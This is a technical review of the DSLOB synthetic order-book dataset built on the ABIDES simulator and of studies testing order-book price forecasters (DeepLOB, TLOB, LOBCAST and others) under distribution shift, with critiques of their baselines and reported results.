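DSLOB is a dataset of simulated order books in which the price jumps suddenly on half of the days. Cao, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) built it to compare how well AdaRNN, a transformer and DeepLOB forecast the mid-price before and after a shock. Their short paper, *A Synthetic Limit Order Book Dataset for Benchmarking Forecasting Algorithms*, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on distribution shifts.

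The DSLOB paper gives two reasons for using a simulation. Free order-book data are scarce, and real data have no labels marking where a shock begins. Researchers comparing calm and stressed trading in real data must choose the dividing line, which can affect the result. In a simulation, they set the time and size of each shock, so every snapshot has a label. A simulation can also produce many more shocks. DSLOB has about 180 shock days, while FI-2010 covers only ten trading days.

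### The ABIDES simulator

DSLOB runs on ABIDES, an open-source market simulator described in Byrd, Hybinette and Balch's *ABIDES* (2019). The simulator has three components: an exchange, trading programs called agents, and a kernel that keeps time and delivers all messages. The agents' orders determine the price. The exchange matches each incoming order with the best-priced order in the book, and takes the oldest first if several have the same price. Agents cannot look inside the exchange, so they have to request the latest price and wait for the reply. The kernel adds delays for the network and for the agent's computing time.

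Each agent has its own random number generator, so researchers can repeat a simulated day with a single change and attribute every difference between the two runs to that change. To study market impact, Byrd and colleagues simulated 30 September 2008 with and without one large purchase at 10:00, an experiment that is impossible on a real exchange. They found that the purchase affected prices well after the order. DSLOB could have used the same feature to run each shock day again without the shock, but the paper describes only separate calm days and shock days.

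### Four kinds of trader

The simulated market in DSLOB has 161 agents.

| Agent | Number | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | Places limit orders of random size and direction |
| Value | 100 | Buys if its estimate of the share's true value suggests a rise, sells if it suggests a fall |
| Momentum | 10 | Compares a short and a long average of past mid-prices and trades in the direction of the trend |
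| Market maker | 1 | Places orders on both sides of the book every five seconds |

The share's true value, called the fundamental, is a random series that the simulator generates. Value agents receive a noisy reading of it and combine this with what they believed before. If the fundamental is x(t) now, then after a time Δ it has a normal distribution with

average = μ + e^(−θΔ) · (x(t) − μ)

variance = σ² / (2θ) · (1 − e^(−2θΔ))

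This is the continuous-time version of the earlier example series, with persistence φ = e^(−θΔ). *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) reports that ABIDES measures time in nanoseconds and prices in cents. The mean μ in DSLOB is 100,000, so the share is worth about $1,000. On calm days θ is 10⁻¹², so a deviation from the mean halves in about 12 minutes.

With σ² also at 10⁻¹², the fundamental has a long-run variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7 cents. It therefore hardly moves on calm days, and nearly all movement in the mid-price must come from the agents' noisy readings and the way they trade.

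Some of the published settings can't be right. Each noise agent is listed as waiting between 1 and 100 nanoseconds before its next order, which would give about a billion orders per second for the whole group, so the unit is presumably a mistake. This matters because the order rate determines how much time the input window of 100 snapshots covers, and the paper does not give that time.

### How a shock enters

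Between one and two hours after the opening, at a random time T, the fundamental jumps by an amount S. The jump is up or down with equal probability:

S ~ Normal(d · μ_s, σ_s²), where d is +1 or −1

The jump does not move the market price directly. Value agents notice it when they next read the fundamental, and their orders then push the price towards the new value. Cao and colleagues also make these agents arrive more often after the shock:

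λ(t) = λ₀ before T

λ(t) = λ₀ · (1 + A · e^(−θ_s · (t − T))) from T onwards

λ₀ is the normal arrival rate, A is the size of the surge and θ_s is the speed at which it fades. With A = 2, value agents arrive three times as often as normal right after the shock.

The dataset has 365 simulated days. The table converts the published settings into cents and minutes.

| | No shock | Small shock | Large shock |
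|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Average size of jump | none | 200 cents (0.2%) | 400 cents (0.4%) |
| Standard deviation of jump size | none | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Surge A | none | 2 | 3 |
| Arrival rate right after the shock | normal | 3 times normal | 4 times normal |
| Time for half of the jump to fade | none | 12 minutes | 23 minutes |

The paper's text contradicts these settings. According to the text, large shocks last longer partly because they cause a smaller surge in arrivals than small shocks do, but A is 3 for large shocks and 2 for small ones. This explanation may have been meant to refer to the speed at which the surge fades. For large shocks, that speed is misprinted as 1 × 5⁻¹³, which would end the surge within seconds. If the intended value is 5 × 10⁻¹³, the surge halves every 23 minutes, like the jump.

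Both shocks fade well before the end of a normal trading day. If the jump shrinks at the fundamental's rate, about 33 cents of a small jump and 163 cents of a large one are left after half an hour, and about 5 and 66 cents after an hour. Cao and colleagues test on "data after the shock appears" but don't say when those data end. If the data run until the close, most come from a market that has largely recovered, particularly after small shocks.

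### DeepLOB's architecture

All three models receive DeepLOB's usual input of 100 snapshots. The transformer is simple, with an attention layer followed by ordinary layers that output the price. AdaRNN trains a recurrent network to have similar internal states in different past periods. DeepLOB is the only model designed for order books, which it processes in three stages.

The first stage consists of convolutions, which are small filters that apply the same learned weights at every position. One set of filters combines the price and quantity at each level on each side of the book. The next set combines the two sides of each level, and the last combines all ten levels. Zhang and colleagues explain that the first two sets can form the micro-price, an average of the bid and the ask weighted by the quantities:

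micro-price = I · ask + (1 − I) · bid, where I = Q_bid / (Q_bid + Q_ask)

For the small book with two lots bid at 1.50 and three offered at 1.53, I is 0.4 and the micro-price is 1.512. This is slightly below the mid-price of 1.515 because more lots are offered than bid for. DeepLOB can learn something like the micro-price formula at every level of the book, although the formula is not built into the model.

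The second stage, an Inception module, applies filters of different lengths in parallel to the sequence of snapshots, so the network can detect patterns on several time scales. A recurrent layer of 64 units (a long short-term memory, or LSTM) then processes the result step by step. The network has about 60,000 parameters in total, which is small for a neural network.

The original DeepLOB outputs the probabilities of a rise, a fall and no change. In DSLOB it forecasts a price, so Cao and colleagues must have replaced its output layer, although they don't describe the change. For the original, Zhang and colleagues rescaled each day's data by the mean and standard deviation of the previous five days, because they considered one fixed scaling inappropriate for a year of data. It is unclear whether DSLOB's version did the same, but five-day scaling would have helped little, because the scale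 stays fixed within a day and these shocks start and end within a day.

### The results

Cao and colleagues trained all three models on days without a shock, then tested them on data from before a shock, which should follow the training distribution, and on data from after it. The table gives the root mean squared errors. The paper does not define the ± figures, which are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs.

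| Model | No shock | Small shock | Large shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRNN | 1.02 ± 0.0002 | 1.00 ± 0.0001 | 0.99 ± 0.00004 |
| Transformer | 0.87 ± 0.002 | 1.02 ± 0.006 | 1.08 ± 0.01 |
| DeepLOB | 0.66 ± 0.11 | 1.08 ± 0.07 | 2.25 ± 0.15 |

DeepLOB is the most accurate model in calm trading but by far the least accurate after a large shock, when its error more than triples. The transformer's error rises by about a quarter, and AdaRNN's hardly changes. Cao and colleagues conclude that models without special treatment for distribution shift lose accuracy, unlike AdaRNN, which was designed for it.

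### Why a steady error of 1 is suspicious

AdaRNN is also the least accurate model in calm trading, and its error stays within 0.02 of 1 throughout. If the prices were standardised, a constant forecast would have about the same error, and AdaRNN's error would be steady only because its forecasts don't use the order book.

Whether this is what happened depends on the scaling of the target, which the paper does not state. It does not link to any code that would settle the question either. There are three possibilities:

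- **Each test set was scaled by its own mean and standard deviation.** A constant forecast of the average then scores exactly 1 in every column, very close to AdaRNN's results.
- **All data were scaled by the training statistics.** The constant forecast then scores about 1 before the shock and more afterwards, unless the shocks barely widen the spread of prices. They might not widen it much if most of the test data come from after the recovery or if the mid-price is very noisy on calm days.
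- **The errors are in cents.** AdaRNN would then be tracking a $1,000 share to within about a cent through jumps of $2 and $4, which would be impressive.

The last possibility is hard to believe, because all of AdaRNN's errors would have to fall so close to 1 in unscaled units by coincidence. The ± figures also suggest a constant forecast, since AdaRNN's are roughly 500 to 4,000 times smaller than DeepLOB's. Networks trained from different random starting points normally have somewhat different errors, but they all get the same error if each has learned to output the average. In Qlib's benchmark, by contrast, AdaRNN's results varied noticeably between runs.

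AdaRNN had no real opportunity to learn about change from this training set, because every calm day in DSLOB uses the same simulator settings. Any differences between the periods it matches are due to chance. Matching could even cause a constant forecast, since hidden states that never change have identical distributions in all periods and so satisfy the matching term perfectly. The network may have settled on that solution if the matching term's weight was too high. This is speculation, since the paper doesn't report the weight, but training a plain recurrent network without matching would have tested it.

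If the data were standardised, the other two models do not look very strong either. In the calm market, the transformer's error of 0.87 means it explains about 24% of the variance in the price, and DeepLOB's error of 0.66 means it explains about 56%. After a small shock, both are slightly less accurate than a forecast that always predicts the average.

Even if the table's results are accurate, they don't show that AdaRNN is the best choice. If all columns use the same units and a forecaster runs through both calm and shocked periods, DeepLOB has a lower overall mean squared error than AdaRNN unless more than 13% of the data follow a large shock. For small shocks, the threshold is 78%. Anyone who can detect a large shock could also use DeepLOB in calm trading and switch to a simple forecast after the shock.

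### No comparison with the last price

Cao and colleagues do not report the error of a forecast that repeats the last mid-price. This is a serious omission because all three models receive the latest bid and ask, whose average is the last mid-price.

How well that forecast would do depends on the horizon, which the paper also leaves out. Let ρ be the correlation between mid-prices one horizon apart. On standardised data,

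RMSE of repeating the last price = √(2 · (1 − ρ))

This is below DeepLOB's 0.66 whenever ρ is above 0.78. For the simulated fundamental, the correlation stays that high for about four minutes. The mid-price is noisier, so its correlation may fall faster, but most order-book studies forecast only seconds ahead. At such horizons, repeating the last price could well beat all three models in calm trading. After a shock, its error would rise only while value agents push the price to its new level. It might therefore have been the most accurate and most robust forecast in the table.

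It would also have been useful to test a version of DeepLOB that rescales each input window by its own statistics. Passalis and colleagues had published such a method for order books three years earlier. In DSLOB, all 20 price inputs leave their training range at once after a jump, which may explain much of DeepLOB's failure. Rescaling would not have fitted the simulation perfectly, because the price gradually returns to $1,000, but this return is too slow to matter much over short horizons.

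### The assumption that P(y|x) stays the same

Cao and colleagues define their shocks as temporal covariate shift, which assumes that P(y|x) stays the same. This is partly reasonable for small shocks, because after the fundamental jumps away from $1,000, it returns by the same rule as on calm days. Once the market price has caught up with the fundamental, a model that had learned this rule could in principle still use it, although the price would be far outside the range in its training data.

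The assumption fails right after the jump. Suppose the true value has just risen from $1,000 to $1,002 and no value agent has noticed yet. The order book looks the same as it did a moment earlier. This is a conditional shift, because the same book is now followed by a climb towards $1,002, whereas on a calm day it is followed by a price near $1,000 on average.

The surge in arrivals also makes the price change faster after an identical order book, because value agents who come three or four times as often correct any gap between the price and the true value sooner. For large shocks, Cao and colleagues also halve the speed at which the fundamental returns to its mean, which directly changes how current and later prices relate. DSLOB thus mixes covariate and conditional shift, and we can't tell from its results how much damage each does. Separate runs with only the jump, only the surge or only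 the slower return would be easy to produce in ABIDES and more informative.

### How much the simulated shock resembles a real one

The jumps are small, since many shares move by more than 0.4% on an ordinary day. They are large only compared with the training data, where the fundamental barely moves.

The simulation also lacks the kind of market-maker retreat that thinned the Treasury order book in March 2020. In DSLOB, only the value agents change their behaviour. The single market maker keeps placing orders every five seconds, so the book thins only if the value agents' trades use up orders faster than others replace them. A model that does well on DSLOB could still fail when liquidity disappears.

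Even calm trading in ABIDES differs from trading in a real market. Vyetrenko and colleagues checked simulated markets for statistical patterns that appear in nearly all real ones, such as clusters of high volatility and busy trading at the opening and close, and found significant discrepancies. A more varied set of agents came closer to real data than purely random traders. DSLOB's value agents arrive at a constant average rate outside shocks, so its design does not produce a busy opening.

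Newer simulators are designed to match real data more closely. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, estimate their order-book model from market data and calibrate the timing of events down to the delays at which trading programs race each other. Their simulator also reproduces the way prices partly revert after a large order. *EvoMarket* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, lists ABIDES as lacking both calibration and simulation across days. DSLOB therefore has no slow drift from one day to the next, although such drift is the more common problem for a deployed model.

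ABIDES remains in use because it records what every agent does. *When Quotes Crumble* (2026) uses it to study how liquidity briefly breaks down. The simulation includes market makers that keep cancelling and replacing their orders around the mid-price, and agents that trade more near the open and close and cause clusters of volatility. A new version of DSLOB with these agents would more closely resemble the events of March 2020.

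### Later uses of the table and the name

*Synthetic Data Applications in Finance* (Potluru, Borrajo and colleagues, 2024), a review from J.P. Morgan, reprints DSLOB's results as an example of what simulated data can do. Potluru and colleagues conclude that leading methods such as DeepLOB were not robust to the shocks, and do not comment on AdaRNN's row. The review is not an independent check, because it uses the same numbers and El-Laham and Vyetrenko worked on both papers. Potluru and colleagues also describe calibration as a major limitation of simulators like ABIDES, because it is difficult to find the right number of agents and the right strategies.

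*ARTEMIS* (Ray, 2026) uses the name DSLOB for a different dataset. Ray takes a week of real order-book data in which prices dropped quickly and volatility rose, fits a mean-reverting price process to it, strengthens that process to make the crash more extreme, and adds correlated noise to the other features. This dataset has 85 features per time step and no simulated traders. Results on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

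The description of this dataset is inconsistent. Ray raises the long-run mean of the price process by 20% to get a steeper fall, but in the given formula a higher mean would pull a positive price upwards. The target is volatility in one place and the mid-price return in another. According to one passage, all the data come from the crash week, but according to a figure caption, the training data come from normal trading, the validation data from stress and the test data from the crash. Only the split in the caption would test a distribution shift.

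ARTEMIS is a neural network whose internal state follows a learned random process. It penalises behaviour that would imply riskless profits or implausibly high returns for the risk. The table shows its results on the crash data.

| Model | RMSE | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.012 | 47.6% |
| LSTM | 0.013 | 60.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.014 | 62.4% |
| Informer | 0.027 | 35.6% |
| ARTEMIS | 0.036 | 65.0% |
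| Non-stationary Transformer | 0.086 | 35.0% |

Ray emphasises that ARTEMIS predicted the direction best, scoring 64.96%, and takes this as a sign of resilience in a crash. But this score and the Non-stationary Transformer's 35.04% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always predicted a fall and the other always predicted a rise. A simple feed-forward network in a separate test also scored exactly 35.04%. If about 65% of the outcomes in the crash data are in the same direction, always predicting that direction would do as well as ARTEMIS. Ray does not report that baseline, and elsewhere describes all models as near random on this dataset.

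All six models also forecast size poorly. Their R² values range from about −550 to −91,000, so their squared errors are hundreds to tens of thousands of times larger than those of a trivial forecast. In Ray's test of ARTEMIS's components, the full model has an RMSE of 0.27, more than seven times its value in the main comparison, and Ray does not explain the difference. Removing both economic penalties in that test lowered directional accuracy from 64.9% to 41.8%, which Ray regards as the strongest evidence that the penalties matter. But if the full model always predicts the same direction, the penalties may only have pushed its forecasts to one side of zero.

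## Tests on real order books from other stocks and later dates

Studies on real order books report very different losses of accuracy, and much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers retrained, how much data they used and what the models had to predict. In a benchmark of 15 models, the best one scores more than 20 F1 points lower on recent American data than on old Finnish data. Other studies find that a trained network keeps nearly all its accuracy on stocks that were not in its training data, in one case 18 months after training.

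### The LOBCAST benchmark

Prata and colleagues built LOBCAST, an open-source testing framework, to check whether published order-book forecasting models work outside FI-2010, the dataset of ten Finnish trading days on which their developers had tested them. The study covers 15 models, of which 13 come from papers published between 2017 and 2022 and two are standard networks.

The new data cover six NASDAQ stocks over ten trading days in July 2021 and ten in February 2022, when the crisis over Ukraine made the market more volatile. To get a varied sample, Prata and colleagues grouped 630 stocks into six clusters by features such as volatility and market value, then took the stock nearest the centre of each: Netflix, Cisco, SoFi, Wingstop, Shoals and Landstar. Snapshots are ten events apart, and the models forecast one to ten snapshots ahead.

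The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over five horizons and five random seeds. The claimed scores average only the horizons that each original paper reported.

| Model | Snapshots in window | FI-2010, claimed | FI-2010, reproduced | July 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BINCTABL | 10 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| DLA | 5 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| AxialLOB | 40 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 59.5 | 58.6 |
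| DeepLOB | 100 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| C(TABL) | 10 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| TransLOB | 100 | 87.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| Simple feed-forward network | 100 | 51.8 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| Average of all 15 | | | 61.8 | 57.6 | 55.8 |

On the newer data, all 15 models score between 48 and 61.

TransLOB, from *Transformers for limit order books* (2020), had the highest claimed score, 87.3, but scored about 28 points lower when Prata and colleagues tried to reproduce it, one of the two largest gaps they found. The model passes the order book through convolutions that use only past snapshots and then through transformer blocks. Prata and colleagues suggest that missing code and undeclared settings may explain why so many models fell short of their claims. Neither explanation fits TransLOB well, since its code was public and they mention no missing settings for it, though they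 did have to rewrite it for a different programming framework. Because the cause of the gap is unknown, the claimed score is poor evidence that transformers suit order books.

None of the three best models on FI-2010 uses the common window of 100 snapshots. Prata and colleagues infer that the most useful information is recent. However, the models differ in much more than window length, and DeepLOB, which uses 100 snapshots, narrowly came first on the February 2022 data.

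### Why the scores fell

For the 2021 and 2022 scores, Prata and colleagues retrained every model on six days of the new data instead of reusing the models trained on Finnish data. They used the next two days for validation and the last two for testing. They also searched again for the best learning rate and batch size, because most models did poorly with their old settings. BINCTABL's fall from 82.6 to 61.2 therefore means that its design works less well on the newer data even after retraining. It does not measure how quickly a trained model goes out of date.

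Prata and colleagues suggest two causes for the loss of accuracy. The newer data may be harder to predict, since NASDAQ is a more efficient and liquid market than the Finnish one and produced about three times as many events over the same number of days. The best designs may also overfit FI-2010, because researchers have kept choosing whatever scores well on the same ten days.

Five of the 15 models did better in July 2021 than on FI-2010, whereas harder data alone would have lowered every score. The average model lost only about four points, but the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 42 points to eight, so the best designs lost most of their lead. This favours the overfitting explanation, although the weaker models may also have gained from the new search for settings.

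High scores on FI-2010 are also suspicious because BINCTABL's F1 rises from 81.1 one snapshot ahead to 92.1 ten snapshots ahead, as if the more distant future were easier to forecast. Prata and colleagues suspect noisy labels at short horizons, but these can hardly be the whole explanation, because under the same labelling rule BINCTABL's F1 on the July 2021 data peaks at three snapshots and falls to 59.1 at ten.

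Rescaling also looks less effective in the benchmark. BINCTABL is C(TABL) with bilinear normalisation added, which raised the score by 13 points on FI-2010 but by only 1.5 in July 2021 and 1.1 in February 2022. Tran and colleagues had found a gain of about 22 points over ordinary standardisation on Amazon and Google. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear because the stocks and training settings differ, but a large gain on one market evidently need not carry over to another.

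Higher accuracy did not reliably make money either. Prata and colleagues simulated a simple strategy, without fees, that bought one share on an "up" forecast and sold it on a "down" forecast. It was profitable only for Netflix and Landstar. Because the strategy never shorted a stock, its profits depended heavily on whether the stock rose.

### DeepLOB on five unseen London stocks

When Zhang and colleagues introduced DeepLOB, they tested whether it worked on stocks it had not been trained on. They trained it on data from the first half of 2017 for Lloyds, Barclays, Tesco, BT and Vodafone, used the next three months for validation and tested it on the last three. They then applied the same network, without further training, to HSBC, Glencore, Centrica, BP and ITV over the same test months. The table gives F1 scores.

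| Events ahead | Stocks used in training | Unseen stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.2 | 68.5 |
| 50 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 60.7 | 60.8 |

The network lost less than two points on the unseen stocks at the shortest horizon and nothing at the longest. Its daily accuracy stayed within a narrow range throughout the test, though the newest training data were three months old when the test began.

All ten stocks are among the most liquid in London, so the shift between them was modest. The test also included some adaptation, because DeepLOB scaled each unseen stock's data using that stock's previous five days. A newly listed stock would not have that history on its first day.

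The labels cause a more serious problem, because a model can get many of them right from price moves that have already happened. For the London data, Zhang and colleagues made the labels steadier by comparing the average of the next k mid-prices with the average of the last k. Suppose k is 20, and the mid-price was 100.0 for ten events and then 100.2 for ten. The past average is 100.1. If the price stays at 100.2, the future average is 0.1% higher and the label can be "up", although the price has not moved since the forecast.

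Lee (2024), in *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model*, measured this effect on Apple shares, retraining DeepLOB for each trading day of 2022 on the preceding 20 days. With labels smoothed on both sides, DeepLOB's accuracy at a horizon of 20 events was 65.9%, but a naive rule using only past prices reached 64.8%. When the label instead compared the average future price with the current price, DeepLOB's accuracy was 54.6%, versus about 33% for random guessing.

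The naive rule relies on arithmetic that holds for any stock, so some of DeepLOB's transfer in London was guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues reported no London results for such a rule, so we cannot tell how much.

Lee's other tests suggest that the signal in queue imbalance does transfer across stocks. When a smaller network correctly predicted that the price would move, it got the direction right only 50.3% of the time if it saw just the best bid and ask prices. Adding the imbalance between the bid and ask queues raised this to 70.5%. For Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, adding imbalance raised the figure from about 50% to between 61% and 63%.

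### One model for hundreds of stocks

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from Sirignano and Cont's *Universal features of price formation in financial markets* (2018). Their data cover about 1,000 NASDAQ stocks. They trained a recurrent network to predict whether the next change in the mid-price would be up or down, however long it took to arrive, so random guessing would be right half the time. The labels have no "flat" class and no smoothing, which avoids the problem with DeepLOB's London labels.

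A single network trained on 464 stocks from January 2014 to May 2015 was tested on 25 others from June to August 2015. It was more accurate than networks trained specifically on those stocks in all 25 cases, by an average of 1.45 percentage points. Adding the 25 stocks to its training data would have improved its accuracy by only 0.15 points.

In a second test, Sirignano and Cont applied the network to 500 unseen stocks in two periods after training, June to August 2015 and January to March 2017, without adjusting it. The distribution of accuracy across stocks was about the same in both periods.

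They also compared training periods of different lengths, all ending just before the test month of August 2015. Nineteen months of data gave higher accuracy than six months, three months or one month on each of 50 stocks.

| Shorter training period | Average advantage of 19 months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.2 points |
| 3 months | 3.7 points |
| 6 months | 1.6 points |

Sirignano and Cont recommend training on all available data rather than only a recent window. The older data evidently did no harm here, which suggests that the relation between order book and price had not changed much. But the shorter training periods also contain far less data, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the data's age from the effect of its amount. Training on two equally long periods, one old and one recent, would separate them.

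The 2017 test has a similar gap, because the paper does not report how well a network retrained in 2016 would have done. The old network's stable accuracy shows that it still worked, but if order books had become more informative in the meantime, a retrained network could have been more accurate.

Sirignano and Cont pooled the raw data from all stocks and found that normalising by volatility, volume or spread did not improve the results. With hundreds of stocks in the training set, the price and depth of a new stock probably resemble those of at least one of them. They suggest, but did not test, that pooling could also help in a crisis, because the network would learn from a flash crash in one stock how others might react.

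Prata and colleagues found the same benefit, but smaller. On SoFi, every model except BINCTABL scored higher after training on all six stocks than after training on SoFi alone.

### Why the two bodies of evidence are compatible

The relation between order book and price can be weak but stable. LOBCAST's low scores show that the newer NASDAQ data is less predictable than FI-2010 suggested, while Sirignano and Cont show that the predictable part is similar across stocks and years. LOBCAST's scores also differ little between its two NASDAQ periods, averaging 57.6 in the calmer one and 55.8 in the more volatile one. DeepLOB scored 59.5 in both.

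The prediction tasks also differ. LOBCAST's models predict whether the price will move by more than a fixed percentage, which depends on volatility. Sirignano and Cont predict only the direction of the next price change, so the task stays the same when volatility rises or trading speeds up. The stable accuracy they found may therefore not extend to forecasts over a fixed horizon.

The amount of training data may explain much of the rest. LOBCAST trains on six days of data and the DeepLOB study on six months. Sirignano and Cont's network scored 7.2 points lower when trained on one month of data instead of 19, so six days is probably too little for a large network. Prata and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods could have improved their results. The length of the training period could also explain why the studies disagree about how long the input window should be. Sirignano and Cont's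 network became more accurate when its window grew from 100 price changes to 5,000, or about two hours of trading, whereas LOBCAST's best models on FI-2010 used very short windows.

A relation that is stable across large American stocks may not hold elsewhere. Kurth and colleagues found that one such relation has almost disappeared in small-tick futures. *Deep limit order book forecasting* also found that how well deep learning works depends on a stock's trading characteristics.

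### TLOB and predictability over the years

Berti and Kasneci (2025) introduced two newer models in *TLOB*. The TLOB model is a transformer that applies attention both between snapshots and between the features within a snapshot. MLPLOB replaces attention with ordinary layers that mix information in the same two directions. Both models begin with bilinear normalisation.

The models were tested on the FI-2010 dataset, on Tesla and Intel data from January 2015, and on Bitcoin data from January 2023. Separate models were trained for Tesla, Intel and Bitcoin. The table gives F1 scores averaged over four horizons.

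| Model | FI-2010 | Tesla | Intel | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB | 71.6 | 35.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| BINCTABL | 83.1 | 47.1 | 58.6 | 55.6 |
| MLPLOB | 87.6 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 53.8 |
| TLOB | 86.8 | 48.4 | 66.3 | 56.6 |

Like the models tested in LOBCAST, TLOB scores very high on FI-2010 and much lower on other datasets. On FI-2010, it scores slightly below MLPLOB, the version without attention. On the other datasets, attention helped mainly at longer horizons, where TLOB beat MLPLOB by 4.5 to 7 points. The tests covered only two days for each stock and one day for Bitcoin.

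Berti and Kasneci also conclude that stock prices have become harder to forecast. At a horizon of 50 steps, TLOB scored 66.9 on Intel data from 21 June 2012 and 60.2 on data from 30 January 2015. They attribute the drop to traders exploiting patterns until the patterns disappear.

This is weak evidence because it compares one day with another. Orders within a day share the same news and volatility, even if there are hundreds of thousands of them, as Berti and Kasneci argue. In their own results, TLOB scored 62.1 on the two Intel test days together and 60.2 on the second. If both figures come from the same model, it scored around 64 on the first day, so its scores on consecutive days differed by about four points, more than half of the supposed decline over two and a half years.

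Berti and Kasneci also do not state which data they trained the model for the 2012 test on. They had only one day from 2012, so they may have used the model trained on January 2015. If so, the result is a success for transfer, because the model did better on a day from another year than on its own test period.

In another experiment, they raised the label threshold for Tesla to the average bid-ask spread, so that a move counted only if it covered the main cost of trading. TLOB's F1 was then 41.4 at 50 steps, 36.5 at 100 and 30.8 at 200, compared with about 33 for random guessing. For Intel, 99.99% of labels would have been flat under this rule.

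### Small transformers that read individual orders

Schaurecker and colleagues compared small transformers with much larger models. Their MBOFormer has 7,203 parameters and reads the latest 128 order messages rather than snapshots. Each message adds, cancels or executes an order. A second version, MBOFusion, also receives a summary of recent conditions, including volatility, spread, depth and the rate of events.

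They trained separate models for each market and horizon, with three random seeds, and always tested them on days later than the training days. The table gives macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 1, for forecasts 10 and 100 steps ahead, where one step is ten changes to the order book.

| Model | Parameters | Electricity, 10 | Electricity, 100 | Apple, 10 | Apple, 100 | Bank of America, 10 | Bank of America, 100 |
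|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB | 144,000 | 0.589 | 0.409 | 0.641 | 0.342 | 0.719 | 0.350 |
| BINCTABL | 11,000 | 0.596 | 0.454 | 0.652 | 0.388 | 0.718 | 0.374 |
| TLOB, large | 1,200,000 | 0.617 | 0.463 | 0.653 | 0.391 | 0.731 | 0.383 |
| TLOB, small | 7,200 | 0.613 | 0.466 | 0.656 | 0.395 | 0.732 | 0.374 |
| MBOFormer | 7,200 | 0.651 | 0.472 | 0.665 | 0.397 | 0.735 | 0.375 |
| MBOFusion | 14,000 | 0.659 | 0.460 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.730 | 0.393 |

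One of the two new models scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of market and horizon. The lead at ten steps was clear for European electricity but only 0.009 for Apple and 0.002 for Bank of America. Making TLOB 50 times larger did not consistently improve its scores, so size does not appear to limit these models. A small model is also easier to run at market speed. MBOFormer takes about half a millisecond per forecast on a laptop processor, while the large TLOB takes 2.5 milliseconds.

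MBOFusion's summary of market conditions could in principle help the model adjust to a new regime. Adding the summary improved all four Apple results but only half of the results for the other two markets, and the gains were at most 0.018. Because the summary also adds parameters, the comparison does not isolate its effect.

A live system might not reach these scores, because the label threshold depends on price changes over the whole test period, or over the whole life of each electricity contract. The threshold therefore changes with the test period's volatility, which removes one of the shifts that a deployed classifier would encounter. The comparison between models is still fair, because all the models are tested on the same labels.

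Lee's criticism of smoothed labels also applies here, especially at short horizons. The labels compare two ten-step averages, which are adjacent at a horizon of ten steps, so some of the price change is already visible when the model makes its forecast. The paper compares its models with a baseline that always predicts "flat", but not with a naive rule based on past prices.

The tests also cover only one day for Apple, three for electricity and 14 for Bank of America. The scores barely vary between seeds, but that variation reflects only the randomness of training. Schaurecker and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds do not establish significance across test periods. A lead of 0.009 on a single day could easily change on another.

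### Frozen models in a crisis

No published study appears to have tracked a frozen order-book forecaster's accuracy through a market crisis. Zhang and colleagues tested a frozen DeepLOB over three months of ordinary trading. Sirignano and Cont's first three-month test includes 24 August 2015, when US share prices plunged at the opening, but they report accuracy only for the whole period. Their second test shows only that the network also worked in early 2017. In DSLOB, DeepLOB's error more than tripled after large shocks, but the market was simulated.

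*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk, 2026) comes closest to a crisis test. It forecasts returns three seconds ahead for five cryptocurrencies, using one-second data from January 2022 to October 2025. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk retrained a model based on decision trees on a rolling window and always tested it on later data. The model relied on similar features for all five cryptocurrencies, which supports the idea of relations shared across assets.

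The data include the crypto flash crash of 10 October 2025, when the model's forecasts went far outside their normal range. A strategy that traded immediately at the posted prices made money, while one that posted its own orders and waited had a very different result. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk explain this by adverse selection, in which waiting orders get filled mostly by traders who know more. The profit does not show that the forecasts were accurate, because when prices move that far, getting the direction right a few times can outweigh many large errors. The paper reports trading results for the crash but not forecast errors.

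Prata and colleagues could easily have tested frozen models in LOBCAST, since they had models trained on July 2021 and labelled data for the same six stocks from the more volatile February 2022. Running the old models on the new data and comparing them with the retrained ones would have shown how much accuracy the old models lost after seven months and a rise in volatility, and how much of that loss retraining recovers.

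## Updating the model after deployment

Retraining is the most thorough way to recover accuracy that a frozen model has lost, but it is slow and takes a lot of compute. Updates that need less compute change less of the model and can start sooner. The table lists the main options in order of compute, from least to most.

| Option | What changes | Signal | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing normalisation statistics | Stored means and variances inside the network | Recent inputs | None |
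| Tuning a few parameters | Scales and offsets, or small added matrices | Recent inputs or past outcomes | None, or the full horizon |
| Correction modules | Small layers around a frozen model | Outcomes of recent forecasts | Part or all of the horizon |
| Continuous online learning | Most or all parameters | Outcomes of recent forecasts | The full horizon |
| Scheduled retraining | The whole model | A long stretch of inputs and outcomes | The full horizon, plus the time to the next refit |

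### The wait for outcomes

Suppose a model forecasts the next 100 steps. Its forecast at step 1,000 covers steps 1,001 to 1,100, so it can't be checked in full until step 1,100. At step 1,000, the newest forecast that can be checked in full is the one from step 900.

The wait for new training data is longer after a shock. If the shock comes right after step 1,000, and the input window and forecast horizon are each 100 steps long, the first training example entirely from after the shock has steps 1,001 to 1,100 as input and steps 1,101 to 1,200 as outcome, so it is complete 200 steps after the shock. That is about 38 seconds at the average event rate of the London stocks used for DeepLOB, more than eight days for hourly data, and over nine months for daily prices.

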